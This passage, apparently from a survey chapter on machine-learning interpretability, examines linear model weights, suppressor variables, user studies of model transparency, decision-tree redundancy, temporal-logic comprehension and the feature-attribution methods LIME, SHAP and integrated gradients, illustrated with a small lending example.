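The errors in the last two rows differ by about 2%, and each varied by roughly that much between training runs. Someone who saw only the last model would find a clear curve for X3 and nothing for X5, and would get the origin of the data wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore urge restraint in calling such models interpretable, and suggest giving experts several equally good models instead of one. They think a single model may be enough if the goal is only to automate a decision in a predictable way.

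### What a weight does not reveal

Even when training has only one solution, the weights can mislead. Lipton's example is a model that predicts who will catch flu. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or a weak immune system. Some invented numbers show how this happens:

| | Vaccinated people who catch flu | Unvaccinated people who catch flu |
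|---|---|---|
| Older | 180 of 900 (20%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Younger | 5 of 100 (5%) | 135 of 900 (15%) |
| Everyone | 185 of 1,000 (18.5%) | 165 of 1,000 (16.5%) |

A linear model whose only input is vaccination gives it a weight of +2 percentage points. If age is also an input, the weight becomes −10 points, and the model fits all four groups exactly. Both weights are correct, but the first describes the difference between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, who in this example also differ in age. A patient who read the first weight as advice would avoid a vaccine that works.

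The same thing can happen when the model is perfect and no feature is missing. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two sensors on a patient's head. The first picks up a brain signal y mixed with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the heartbeat:

x1 = y + d
x2 = d

The best model subtracts the second sensor from the first, y = x1 − x2, and recovers the signal without error. Its weights are 1 and −1, so the second sensor has as large a weight as the first, although it contains no trace of the brain signal. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable because it improves the prediction only by removing something unwanted from another feature. A surgeon who took large weights as a map of where a brain function is located could cut in the wrong place. Haufe and colleagues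 point out that two non-zero weights show only that the signal is present in at least one of the two sensors.

In their second example, x1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the outcome and x2 alone has 0.04, which is practically nothing. The best combination reaches 0.92, and it gives x2 twice the weight of x1. (Part of this is a matter of units. In their data x2 varies much less than x1, and if one rescaled both to the same spread, x2 would have the smaller weight. It would still be far from zero.)

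They also offer a remedy, which for a model with one output amounts to calculating how each feature varies with that output. In the sensor example, x1 − x2 equals y, so x1 varies with the output and x2 does not. The result is 1 and 0 instead of 1 and −1, which correctly shows that the signal is in x1. But the calculation needs the data as well as the weights, and the results no longer describe how to compute the prediction. For ordinary linear regression, one gets the same numbers without the model, by calculating how each feature varies with the true outcome.

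A weight therefore describes how the model's output depends on an input. If the x2 entered into the model increases while x1 stays fixed, the output falls by the same amount. The weight doesn't show that x2 is related to y, or what would happen if x2 changed in the world. For example, a stronger heartbeat would reach both sensors and leave the prediction unchanged.

Räz accepts that weights depend on which features the model includes, but sets the problem aside because it concerns using a model to understand the world, not understanding the model itself. This distinction is a good one, and it shows that the textbook's sentence is ambiguous, since "how the inputs affect the output" could refer to the model's prediction or to the real outcome. A linear model shows how the inputs affect its prediction, but many people who want interpretability, such as Lipton's scientist looking for causes,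 need to know how they affect the real outcome.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) goes further and claims that such examples refute the idea that linear models are easy to interpret. This is too strong, since hardly any model is easier to work through than x1 − x2. The examples do show that a feature can have a weight without being related to the outcome.

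That step matters outside brain research. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure rises with age, a good model may use age to correct the reading, and a doctor who saw the weight on age might mistake it for a risk factor. Similarly, the weight on gender in a hiring model is not enough to tell whether the model is discriminating or removing an effect of gender from some other feature. Haufe and colleagues add that generalised additive models have the same problem, and that authors who call these models interpretable rarely specify which conclusions a reader may draw from them. They grant that a model with few features leaves fewer to investigate.

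### What people do with a model they can read

If simple models are useful because people understand them, experiments should be able to detect this. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 online participants, using the apartment model from the start of this section.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan. One group had no model. The other four had a model with either two or eight features, and its weights were either shown or hidden. The researchers built the two models so that their rounded predictions agreed on the ordinary apartments, and everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment, so the four groups with a model differed almost only in how it looked on the screen. For each apartment, participants guessed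 what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

The first ten apartments in the test were ordinary. The eleventh had one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the twelfth, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms. Because the model adds $350,000 for each bathroom, it predicted a price of about $1.5 million for the twelfth.

| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Guessing the model's prediction | Following the model | Resisting its worst errors |
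|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Best with two visible weights | No clear difference | Worse with visible weights |
| 2 | 750 | Prices close to the US average | Best with two visible weights | No clear difference | Worse with visible weights |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate first | Not tested | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about odd apartments | Not tested | Not tested | Worse with visible weights, unless people saw the warning |

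The column on following the model compares the group that saw two weights with the group that saw eight features and no weights. The last column covers invented apartments with three bathrooms. Results for the real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms were less consistent. In the first two experiments, people who saw the weights estimated its price less accurately, but they did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction.

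The result on guessing supports the claim that a small linear model is simulatable, but it also shows how quickly this property disappears as weights are added. People who saw eight weights were worse at guessing the predictions than the other groups, including those who saw no weights. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result was the same in both experiments that tested guessing.

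Understanding the model didn't make people use it better. On ordinary apartments, they would have done best to copy its prediction. Those who saw a two-feature model with its weights departed from the prediction about as much as those who saw an eight-feature model without them. The first experiment was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so a smaller benefit could have gone undetected. The finding is consistent with *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), which reports that the number of features had no detectable effect on whether people could recognise the more accurate model.

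The harm on odd apartments is more surprising, and later experiments suggest a cause. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people were too busy with the weights to notice that an apartment had three bathrooms and one bedroom. Visible weights did no harm when people had already priced each apartment themselves, and the harm mostly disappeared when a message in red pointed out the strange layout. The weights seem to have distracted people from the apartment, so it may help to ask users for their own judgement first, or to show the weights only on request.

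The participants were members of the public who were paid between $1 and $2.50 to judge apartments, and doctors or loan officers who use a model every day might behave differently. The eight-feature model also had a negative weight on the number of rooms, to correct for bedrooms and bathrooms, which may have looked like a mistake to people unfamiliar with correlated features.

Newer work on additive models has mostly tested whether people can read the curves. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) reports a study of a model whose curves depend on conditions, as the effect of a guarantor depends on income in the lending example. Twenty-five people, from novices to experts, received instructions and then worked out what a feature contributed or how a prediction would change. They answered 83% of the five warm-up questions correctly.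 This is evidence that people can learn to read such plots, at least for an artificial model. The study didn't test whether they would catch a mistake or make a better decision.

### How readers found the errors in the pneumonia model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' own experience is a good argument for transparency. They could invent apartments that their model would misprice because they had read its weights and seen how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. With a black box, they would have had to search for such cases. Their participants, who saw the same weights on the screen but had a different task, mostly missed the errors.

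The pneumonia case also depended on people who had time to examine a model before anyone used it. Caruana (2017) traced the case back beyond the usual story of doctors spotting asthma on a curve, to a mid-1990s project that compared several kinds of model for deciding which pneumonia patients to admit. Neural networks were the most accurate, but another program, which learned explicit rules, had produced the rule that asthma means less risk. The team feared that the networks had learned the same thing where nobody could see it, so they chose logistic regression, a kind of linear model, for use on patients.

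The curves came about twenty years later and revealed more. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana explained that the additive model also predicted lower risk for patients with chest pain or heart disease. The older program had learned no rules about either, so the team had not known of the problem. Caruana believes that the neural network of the 1990s had learned these patterns too. In the later talk, which used the same model, he warned of sudden jumps at round numbers, which a curve can show but a single weight cannot. These jumps almost always come from human habits or policies, not biology.

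This is evidence that additive models help people find errors, and it is stronger than a claim that people can plot them. But the curve showed only that the model lowered the predicted risk, and people had to use their medical knowledge to explain why. Repairing the model takes similar knowledge. The talk also lists an obstructed airway among the conditions that lowered the predicted risk, so deleting only the asthma effect might leave part of the problem in place for some of the same patients.

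### Rudin's view: constraints for each domain

Rudin defends such models in general terms. She says an interpretable model is usually constrained in form so that it is useful to someone or fits what is known about the subject. For example, a lender might require that a higher income never lowers the score. Other constraints include additivity, laws of physics and a limit on the number of features. She rejects an all-purpose definition of interpretability because the constraints that matter depend on the field.

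She also denies that such constraints generally reduce accuracy, at least where the features are meaningful. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms came within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. The predictions improved because researchers could read the results, find faults in the data and try again. By contrast, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) wrote in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that logistic regression and single decision trees are often significantly less accurate than opaque models. The disagreement is partly about which models to compare, because Caruana also reports that additive models match neural networks on medical problems.

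Some of Rudin's reasons for preferring small models don't depend on whether people understand them. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error. A rule that needs only age and the number of past crimes avoids most of that risk.

Rudin's view partly answers Lipton's demand for a definition, since Lipton never required the whole field to share one. If an author follows Rudin and writes "the score never falls as income rises, and the model uses five features", anyone can check that claim. Rudin's general description is less helpful. Whether a model is "useful to someone" has to be tested with that person, and a model can satisfy a constraint and still be impossible to follow, as an additive model with ten thousand curves would be. Rudin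 allows for this by placing models on a spectrum from fully transparent to lightly constrained. But then "interpretable" covers both models that people understand completely and ones they barely understand, and authors still have to explain what their particular constraint lets a reader do.

Rules of thumb can't replace that explanation. Rudin recommends models with few features partly because people can handle only about five to nine things at once. Eight is within that range, yet the participants who saw eight weights found the apartment model harder to predict than the other participants did. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) defends building interpretability into medical models, but he doubts that very simple ones will be feasible and prefers neural networks with some interpretable parts. He also thinks researchers do not yet adequately understand what kind of knowledge interpretable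 models provide.

A constraint's effect on accuracy also depends on what a reader wants from it. Suppose a brain researcher wants every weight to mark a sensor that contains the signal. The model x1 − x2 breaks this rule, so the researcher must drop x2 and predict y from x1 alone. If the signal and the heartbeat vary equally, the best such model explains only half of the variation in y, whereas x1 − x2 explains all of it.

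## Decision trees and rule lists

Decision trees have an even better reputation for interpretability than linear models. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, wrote that linear regression gives a "fairly interpretable" picture of the data, but that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+". He gave an F to random forests, which combine the votes of 50 or 100 trees for each prediction.

Breiman gave trees a B for accuracy and forests an A+, and he had measurements to support these grades. On a test set of 5,000 letters of the alphabet, for example, a single tree got 12.4% wrong and a forest 3.4%. But he asserted the two grades for interpretability without any measurements, and he didn't define interpretability beyond treating it as another word for simplicity.

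Breiman offered an anecdote instead. In the late 1970s he studied why criminal trials in Colorado took so long. He grew a large decision tree that predicted the time from arraignment to sentencing, projected it on a screen and explained it to a group of judges. One branch separated District N, where delays were longer, from the other districts. Breiman didn't comment on this, but as he left he overheard a judge telling a colleague that it was no surprise, because District N had been "dragging their feet".

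The judge had picked out a branch with a plain meaning, which is some evidence that the tree was decomposable. But Breiman had just explained the tree, and nobody asked the judges to use it to predict a delay. The judge's remark also went beyond what the tree showed, since the delays in District N might have come from a shortage of courtrooms.

Breiman thought an analysis should aim for "accurate information" rather than interpretability, and he showed that a forest could provide such information. Using records of 155 hepatitis patients, he scrambled one feature at a time and measured how much worse the forest's predictions became. Two features stood out, and either one alone predicted survival almost as well as all 19 together. A logistic regression on the same patients had pointed to two different features and made more errors. So he learned more about the patients from the forest, despite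 its F for interpretability, than from the regression that doctors could read. The grades seem to measure how easily a person can follow a model's steps, which is closer to simulatability than to Lipton's aim of gaining information.

### How a tree divides up the cases

Räz describes how CART, a common training procedure, grows a tree. It starts with all the training cases in one group. It tries every feature and every cut-off, such as an income above or below $40,000, and keeps the split that brings the predictions closest to the recorded outcomes. It then splits each of the two new groups in the same way, and continues until the tree reaches a set size. Finally, it prunes branches to reach a chosen balance between accuracy and size.

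The finished tree divides all possible inputs into regions R1, R2, …, Rm and gives each region a single prediction, c1, c2, …, cm:

f(x) = c1·I(x in R1) + c2·I(x in R2) + … + cm·I(x in Rm)

Here I is 1 if the input lies in the region and 0 if it doesn't. The regions don't overlap, so only one term counts for any input.

The small lending model, which approves anyone with a high income or a guarantor, needs only two questions:

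1. Is the applicant's income high? If so, approve.
2. If not, is there a guarantor? If so, approve. Otherwise, refuse.

This tree has three regions, because applicants with a high income are in the same region whether or not they have a guarantor. It is also a rule list, a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits decides the case. A rule list is a tree with a single long branch, written as text.

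CART chooses the best split at each step, but this doesn't guarantee the best tree overall, and small changes in the training data can produce a different tree. Even with perfect data, more than one tree may fit equally well. In the lending example, a tree that starts with the guarantor fits the four rows just as well. The two trees make the same decisions, but for an applicant with both a high income and a guarantor, one tree tests only the income and the other only the guarantor.

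### Conditions that make no difference

People often treat the path through a tree as the explanation of its prediction, but a path can include conditions that didn't affect the prediction. In the tree above, an applicant with a low income and a guarantor reaches approval through two conditions, "low income" and "guarantor". The low income made no difference, because the lender approves everyone who has a guarantor, but someone reading the path might think it contributed to the decision.

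Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, define a reason more strictly. A set of features is enough to explain a prediction if keeping their values fixed guarantees the same prediction, whatever the values of the other features. The set is minimal if leaving out any one of them would break the guarantee. A path is redundant if it contains a condition that one could leave out. Their procedure for shortening a path is simple:

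1. Leave out one condition.
2. Check whether the remaining conditions still rule out every path to a different decision.
3. If they do, drop the condition for good. If they don't, put it back.
4. Repeat for each of the other conditions.

For the applicant with only a guarantor, the minimal reason is "guarantor". The procedure drops "low income" because the only path to refusal requires having no guarantor, and it keeps "guarantor" because a refusal would be possible without that condition.

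Starting with the guarantor would fix this path but create the same problem for applicants who have only a high income. Izza and colleagues prove that no order of questions avoids it. Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least one of ten conditions. Whichever condition the tree checks first, it can approve the applicants who meet it, but it must still check the other nine for everyone else. An applicant who meets only the last condition checked therefore has a path of ten conditions, although that one is enough for approval. Every tree that decides all cases correctly contains such a path, so better training can't remove it.

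To find out how common redundancy is in practice, Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets using ITI, an established tree learner, and Interpretable AI, which its makers designed to produce interpretable trees. They limited the Interpretable AI trees to a depth of six questions. They also examined trees that others had published.

| Trees | Redundant paths |
|---|---|
| Trained with Interpretable AI | 32.1% on average |
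| Trained with ITI | 46.9% on average |
| 24 examples from textbooks and articles | 11% to 80%, depending on the tree |
| Four published trees from programs that search for optimal small trees | 55% to 75%, depending on the tree |

One of the textbook examples is the first tree in *Classification and Regression Trees*, which Breiman wrote with three colleagues in 1984. Two of its four paths contain an unnecessary condition. The four optimal trees came from two programs that Rudin helped develop, so redundancy also affects models built by people who care a great deal about interpretability.

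In shallow trees, each redundant path usually has only one or two conditions too many. The tree that Interpretable AI produced for a lending dataset had 23 paths, of which 73% were redundant, but on average only a quarter of the features on those paths were unnecessary. A tree for recognising handwritten digits had 61 paths and no redundancy at all. Deep trees did much worse. One path in a tree for a thyroid dataset was 40 conditions long, although five or six features were enough to guarantee the prediction. (Repetition probably accounts for part of this gap, since ITI's trees can test the same feature several times on one path.)

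Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means having short explanations, decision trees shouldn't count as interpretable, and that trees need explaining. Their results support this conditional claim. But a redundant path still correctly records how the tree reached its decision, because the program checked the applicant's income before it checked for a guarantor. A person can work through the path step by step, so redundancy doesn't make a small tree less simulatable. It does mean that readers can't assume every condition on the path mattered. Izza and colleagues worry that an unnecessary condition could distract a doctor from the symptoms that determined a diagnosis. That is plausible, but they didn't test it with doctors.

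A minimal reason can also leave out many others that are equally sufficient. For one path of ten conditions, Izza and colleagues found 39 minimal reasons, each with two to four features. A person given one of them would learn something true, but not that there were 38 others. The same problem arises on a smaller scale for the applicant with both a high income and a guarantor, because each is a minimal reason by itself.

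Trees are better at showing what would have to change to get a different decision. Izza and colleagues prove that every smallest set of features that could change a tree's decision corresponds to a path to a different decision. The refused applicant can therefore read the two smallest changes that would lead to approval directly from the tree. Finding the minimal reasons requires an additional calculation, which takes well under a second for trees of this size.

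### Tests of trees and rules with people

Whether people understand these models may depend on what they have to understand. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (Piltaver et al., 2016) quotes one definition of comprehensibility based on the logic behind a single prediction and another based on how well people grasp the whole model. A very large tree can meet the first definition but not the second.

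In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) had inexperienced users solve problems with decision trees, rules or decision tables. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with their outcomes, like the four-row table for the lending model. People were more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables. All of these formats can represent the same decisions, so the advantage came from the layout. The result counts against giving trees the top grade, though it doesn't show that people can't read them.

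Piltaver and colleagues (2014) report that an earlier study found trees easier to understand than rules. They suspect that its participants rated some simple trees as hard to understand because the trees contradicted their existing beliefs. If so, asking people how comprehensible a model is partly measures whether they agree with it, and the Colorado judge's reaction may have had the same cause. Piltaver and colleagues also cite evidence that a few long rules are harder to understand than a larger number of shorter ones of the same total length, so limiting a model's size is an imperfect substitute for testing whether people understand it.

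Robotics researchers often write rules for what a robot may do in temporal logic, a formal language with symbols for "always" and "at some point". A formula might state that a quantity z must stay below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 in which researchers claimed that people can interpret such formulas, but none of those researchers had tested the claim on anyone but themselves.

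Siu and colleagues then ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, the field that uses such languages. Participants saw positions from capture the flag played on a grid, each with a set of rules for the blue team. They had to judge whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether some of those plans could lose, or whether no plan could obey the rules. The rules appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. Everyone practised with feedback first, and they earned more for correct answers.

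On average, participants judged 45% of their 30 cases correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the rule sets were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to prefer the English text, but Siu and colleagues found no significant difference between the three formats, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main difficulty.

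People usually judged valid rules correctly, but when the rules allowed the blue team to lose, they missed this more than half the time. Siu and colleagues suggest that many participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. Those familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. This combination is worrying if experts are to check a robot before anyone uses it.

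These results don't carry over directly to a loan officer with a small tree. The participants had to consider every plan a set of rules allowed, whereas an officer only has to follow the path for one applicant. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which students and researchers trained in temporal logic judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. Those participants did better than the capture-the-flag players, though they had more training and only two answers to choose from. The capture-the-flag experiment is stronger evidence about people who want to know what a whole model will do, for example before a bank starts using it, and for them being able to read each rule may not be enough.

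Better teaching might help, but so far it hasn't clearly done so. In *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested active learning, in which people work on a problem themselves instead of only reading about it. They compared a group without active learning, a group with it, and a group that also received feedback. Overall accuracy was 65%, which is higher than in the first experiment but still means that about one judgement in three was wrong. There was no significant difference between the groups.

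Papers have continued to make the claim despite these findings. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) begins by calling temporal logic a "compact and interpretable language", but its method doesn't require users to write any. They label example sequences of events as acceptable or not, and the program works out the formula. If a user accepts "pick up, then deliver" but rejects doing both at once, the program discards every formula inconsistent with those labels. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) similarly presents a system that lets non-experts check and correct a specification without reading its formal syntax, and its evaluation includes a user study. Both may be good ways to help people, but their success would be evidence that the examples and feedback work, not that people can read the logic.

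### Räz's two paradigms

Small trees and linear models are both standard examples of interpretable models, so both should have any property that all interpretable models share. Räz looked for such a property, considering only how well a person can understand the function that a trained model computes, not how training produced it. If no shared property turns up even for this narrow notion of interpretability, a broader notion is unlikely to have one.

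He argues that people understand the two kinds of model in opposite directions. With a linear model, they start from the formula, consider one feature at a time, and apply what they learn about one case to all the others.

People reading a tree first see how its questions divide the whole range of cases into regions, then look up the prediction for a region. The prediction for one region gives no information about the others. For example, knowing that the lender approves everyone with a high income doesn't help people predict its decisions on the remaining applicants.

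Decision trees and linear models also differ in how much their form limits what they can fit. A tree can keep growing until it fits any finite set of training cases perfectly, but by then nobody can understand it. A tree is therefore interpretable only if someone limits its size, which usually makes it less accurate. A linear model can have too many features, but it can't curve to fit every case. Räz therefore calls them two paradigms of interpretability, with linear models depending on a simple formula and trees on a simple way of dividing up the inputs.

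He then checks whether linear models and trees share a mathematical property. Linear functions are continuous, so they have no sudden jumps, and smooth, so they have no sharp corners. They are also monotone, so raising a feature always moves the prediction in the same direction. Trees generally have none of these properties. A tree that splits apartments at 750 square feet can predict a much higher price at 751 than at 750, and a tree for medical risk can predict more risk for people in their fifties than for those who are younger or older. The only functions in both families are constants, which come from a tree with no questions or a linear model with all its weights at zero. Constants are the easiest functions to understand, but they are useless to a lender because they give every applicant the same prediction.

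This argument rules out the properties that Räz lists, but there may be others. Simplicity is a more promising candidate, since people can understand a linear model with few features and a tree with few questions. However, it is hard to find one measure of simplicity that applies to both.

Räz tests this idea on a method that combines the two, multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). Its building blocks are functions such as max(0, x − t), which is zero up to a chosen point t and then rises in a straight line. The zero part divides up the inputs, much as a tree does, and the straight part behaves like a linear model. Training adds these blocks in pairs, and can multiply blocks for different features to represent interactions. It then removes the least useful terms one by one, and chooses the version with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. The lending model has a short form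 of this kind:

f = 1 − max(0, 1 − x1) · max(0, 1 − x2)

The product is 1 only for the applicant who has neither a high income nor a guarantor, and 0 for everyone else.

MARS also has properties that make it easier to read. Its terms can be sorted by how many features they involve, and a person can plot those that involve one or two. MARS doesn't unite the two paradigms under a single kind of simplicity, though, because the score that chooses the final model adds up two separate measures of complexity, one for the number of features and one for the number of splits. Suppose one model of apartment prices uses five features with one split, and another uses two features with four splits. Which is simpler depends on how many splits count as much as one feature, and Räz says that no theory determines this. The designer has to choose the ratio, perhaps by seeing what predicts best.

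This shows only that MARS lacks a common measure; one may still be possible. Räz has a more general reason for doubting that interpretability can be measured on a single scale. He finds that it depends on the number of inputs, the size of the model, how irregular the effect of each feature is, and how the features interact. Improving one of these can make another worse, and the same factor doesn't always affect interpretability in the same way. For example, a path with four questions is an interaction among four features, which would be hard to follow in most formulas but is easy to follow in a small tree because it consists of four yes-or-no answers.

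Räz agrees with Lipton that interpretability is not a single concept, but denies that this makes it ill-defined. He argues that in each case one can say clearly what a person understands about the model and how. He compares this with mathematics, where different theorems need different methods of proof, yet mathematicians can check whether a given proof is acceptable. His descriptions of linear models and trees support the claim that one can say clearly what a person understands. Statements such as "each feature adds a fixed amount" or "seven questions divide the applicants into eight groups" are definite, and readers can check them.

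The comparison with proofs helps Räz less. Proofs use many methods, but they all have to meet one standard, which is that every step must follow from what came before. If interpretability were like this, all interpretable models would have to meet a common standard, and Räz hasn't supplied one. His general account of understanding comes closest. It says that a person understands a function if they can, for instance, predict how changes to the input will affect the output. But that is an ability in people, and experiments like those with the apartment prices and the capture-the-flag rules have to test whether a particular model gives it to them.

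If interpretable models share a property, it is probably not a property of the function alone. Räz himself stresses that people understand a function through how it is presented. The lending function can appear as a table with four rows, as a tree, or as a network with thousands of unnecessary parts that cancel one another out. All three give the same output for every applicant, so they share every mathematical property of the function, yet only the table and the tree are easy to read. Any common property would therefore have to concern how a model is written down or what people can do with it.

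## Feature attribution: LIME, SHAP and gradient methods

People can read linear models and decision trees only if their form is restricted. Feature attribution avoids this restriction by adding a simple explanation to each prediction, usually one number per feature, so a lender can train whatever model predicts best. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced one such method, LIME, in *Why Should I Trust You?* and claimed that it explains the predictions of any classifier "in an interpretable and faithful manner".

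Anyone who can run the model can test whether an explanation is faithful to it, but whether readers understand the explanation has to be tested with readers. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that specialists can follow explanations that lay people can't, and that a linear model or a gradient "may or may not be interpretable", since no user can take in hundreds of weights. LIME therefore limits how many features an explanation can include.

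### LIME

LIME stands for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It fits a surrogate model around one input:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person would recognise, such as the words of a message or the patches of an image. Record each part as present (1) or absent (0).
2. Make many altered copies of the input by switching off random parts.
3. Run the model on every copy and note its output.
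4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a linear model with at most K non-zero weights to the outputs. These weights are the explanation.

The surrogate g is the one that minimises the weighted error

L = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the original model, x the original input, z an altered copy of x, and z′ the list of ones and zeros that represents z. D measures distance, and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

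The applicant in the last row of the lending table has both a high income and a guarantor, so there are only four possible copies. If LIME draws them equally often, and each feature switched off multiplies a copy's weight by q, the best surrogate gives each feature a weight of q/(1 + q). If all four copies count equally (q = 1), each feature gets 1/2. If q is 1/2, each gets 1/3, and as q shrinks towards zero, so do both feature weights. The lender's rule stays the same throughout, so only the width of the neighbourhood changes how much the features seem to matter. A limit of one feature (K = 1) would add an arbitrary choice, because LIME would have to drop one of two features that have the same role in the rule.

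LIME can still reveal faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% held-out accuracy. The explanation for one message's prediction listed words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The held-out messages contained the same words, so held-out accuracy couldn't reveal the problem.

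They also describe cases in which LIME must fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the tone covers them all. And if the model is highly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the copies and showing the result to the user. They considered LIME fairly robust to the random sampling in step 2, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that users should not overlook the uncertainty this sampling adds to the explanations.

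### SHAP

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) objected that LIME's designers had chosen its distance weights by rule of thumb. Their alternative, SHAP, uses Lloyd Shapley's 1953 formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. SHAP treats the features as the members and the model's output as the earnings.

Let v(S) be the model's expected output when only the features in the set S are known. The Shapley value of feature i among n features is

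φi = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change that feature i makes when it joins S, and the first is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. So the formula adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each one makes. For the applicant with both features, starting from a reference applicant with neither, there are two orders:

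| Order | Change from income | Change from guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantor first | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The result depends on the reference, which for SHAP is usually a set of background cases. If the background contains all four kinds of applicant equally often, the average output is 3/4, so only 1/4 remains to explain and each feature gets 1/8.

The attribution also depends on what "unknown" means. Suppose a different lender looks only at income, half of all applicants have a high income, and a person's postcode always reveals which half they belong to. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected output given the known features. Knowing the postcode is then as good as knowing the income, so for an applicant with a high income the two features get 1/4 each, although the lender never uses the postcode. To simplify the calculation, Lundberg and Lee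 also allow users to treat features as independent, which gives the postcode 0 and the income 1/2. The first result describes what the postcode reveals about the prediction, and the second describes what the model uses.

An exact calculation of Shapley values must cover every set of features, and 30 features have over a billion sets. Lundberg and Lee proved that a regression like LIME's also recovers these values if each copy gets the weight (M − 1) / [C(M, k) · k · (M − k)], where M is the number of parts, k is the number present in the copy, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts from M. The weight is infinite for the original and for the copy with nothing present, so the surrogate has to match the model on both. LIME doesn't require this match. With q = 1, its surrogate gives the two lending features the same weights as SHAP but predicts 1.25 for an applicant whose true output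 is 1.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

The gradient, (∂f/∂x1, ∂f/∂x2), lists how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. It requires features that vary continuously, so let income and the guarantee take any value from 0 to 1. At (1, 1) their sum is 2, well above the cap of 1, so the output stays at 1 if either changes a little, and the gradient is (0, 0). For images, researchers usually display gradients as heat maps.

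Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, regard such zeros as a fault. They require that if an input differs from the reference in only one feature and the outputs differ, this feature must get a non-zero attribution. A gradient breaks the rule whenever the output has levelled off. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the reference x′ to the input x:

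IGi = (xi − x′i) · ∫ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xi dα, with α running from 0 to 1

In the lending example, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Up to the halfway point, the two features sum to less than 1, so both gradients are 1. After that, both are 0. Each integral is therefore 1/2, and each feature's attribution is also 1/2.

Other routes between the two points can give different attributions. If income rises before the guarantee, income gets all the credit, (1, 0), and the opposite order gives (0, 1). Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only single route that always treats interchangeable features alike. The Shapley value also treats them alike, by averaging the routes that raise one feature at a time.

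Both methods split the credit equally here because the example is symmetrical, but they can differ elsewhere. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of two amounts, one based on income and the other on a guarantee, and an applicant's amounts are 1 and 3 respectively. Integrated gradients credits income with the whole offer because the income-based amount is smaller along the whole line. The Shapley values are 1/2 each. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function min(x1, x2), though not the loan example, and call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective".

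### One applicant, two sets of answers

| Method at (1, 1) | Income | Guarantor | What the numbers describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | The effect of a tiny change in one feature |
| Removing one feature at a time | 0 | 0 | The effect of losing one feature and keeping the other |
| Linear surrogate fitted very near the point | 0 | 0 | The best straight-line account of very similar applicants |
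| Linear surrogate fitted equally to all four inputs | 1/2 | 1/2 | The best straight-line account of all kinds of applicant |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | The average change as features arrive in every order |
| Integrated gradients | 1/2 | 1/2 | The change that builds up as both features rise together |

All six rows are correct. An applicant who is about to lose her guarantor needs the second row, which shows that the loan is safe. The last two rows are more useful to an auditor who wants to know how the approval came about, starting from someone the lender would refuse. If a program labels any of these numbers "importance", a reader can't tell from that word which comparison the program made.

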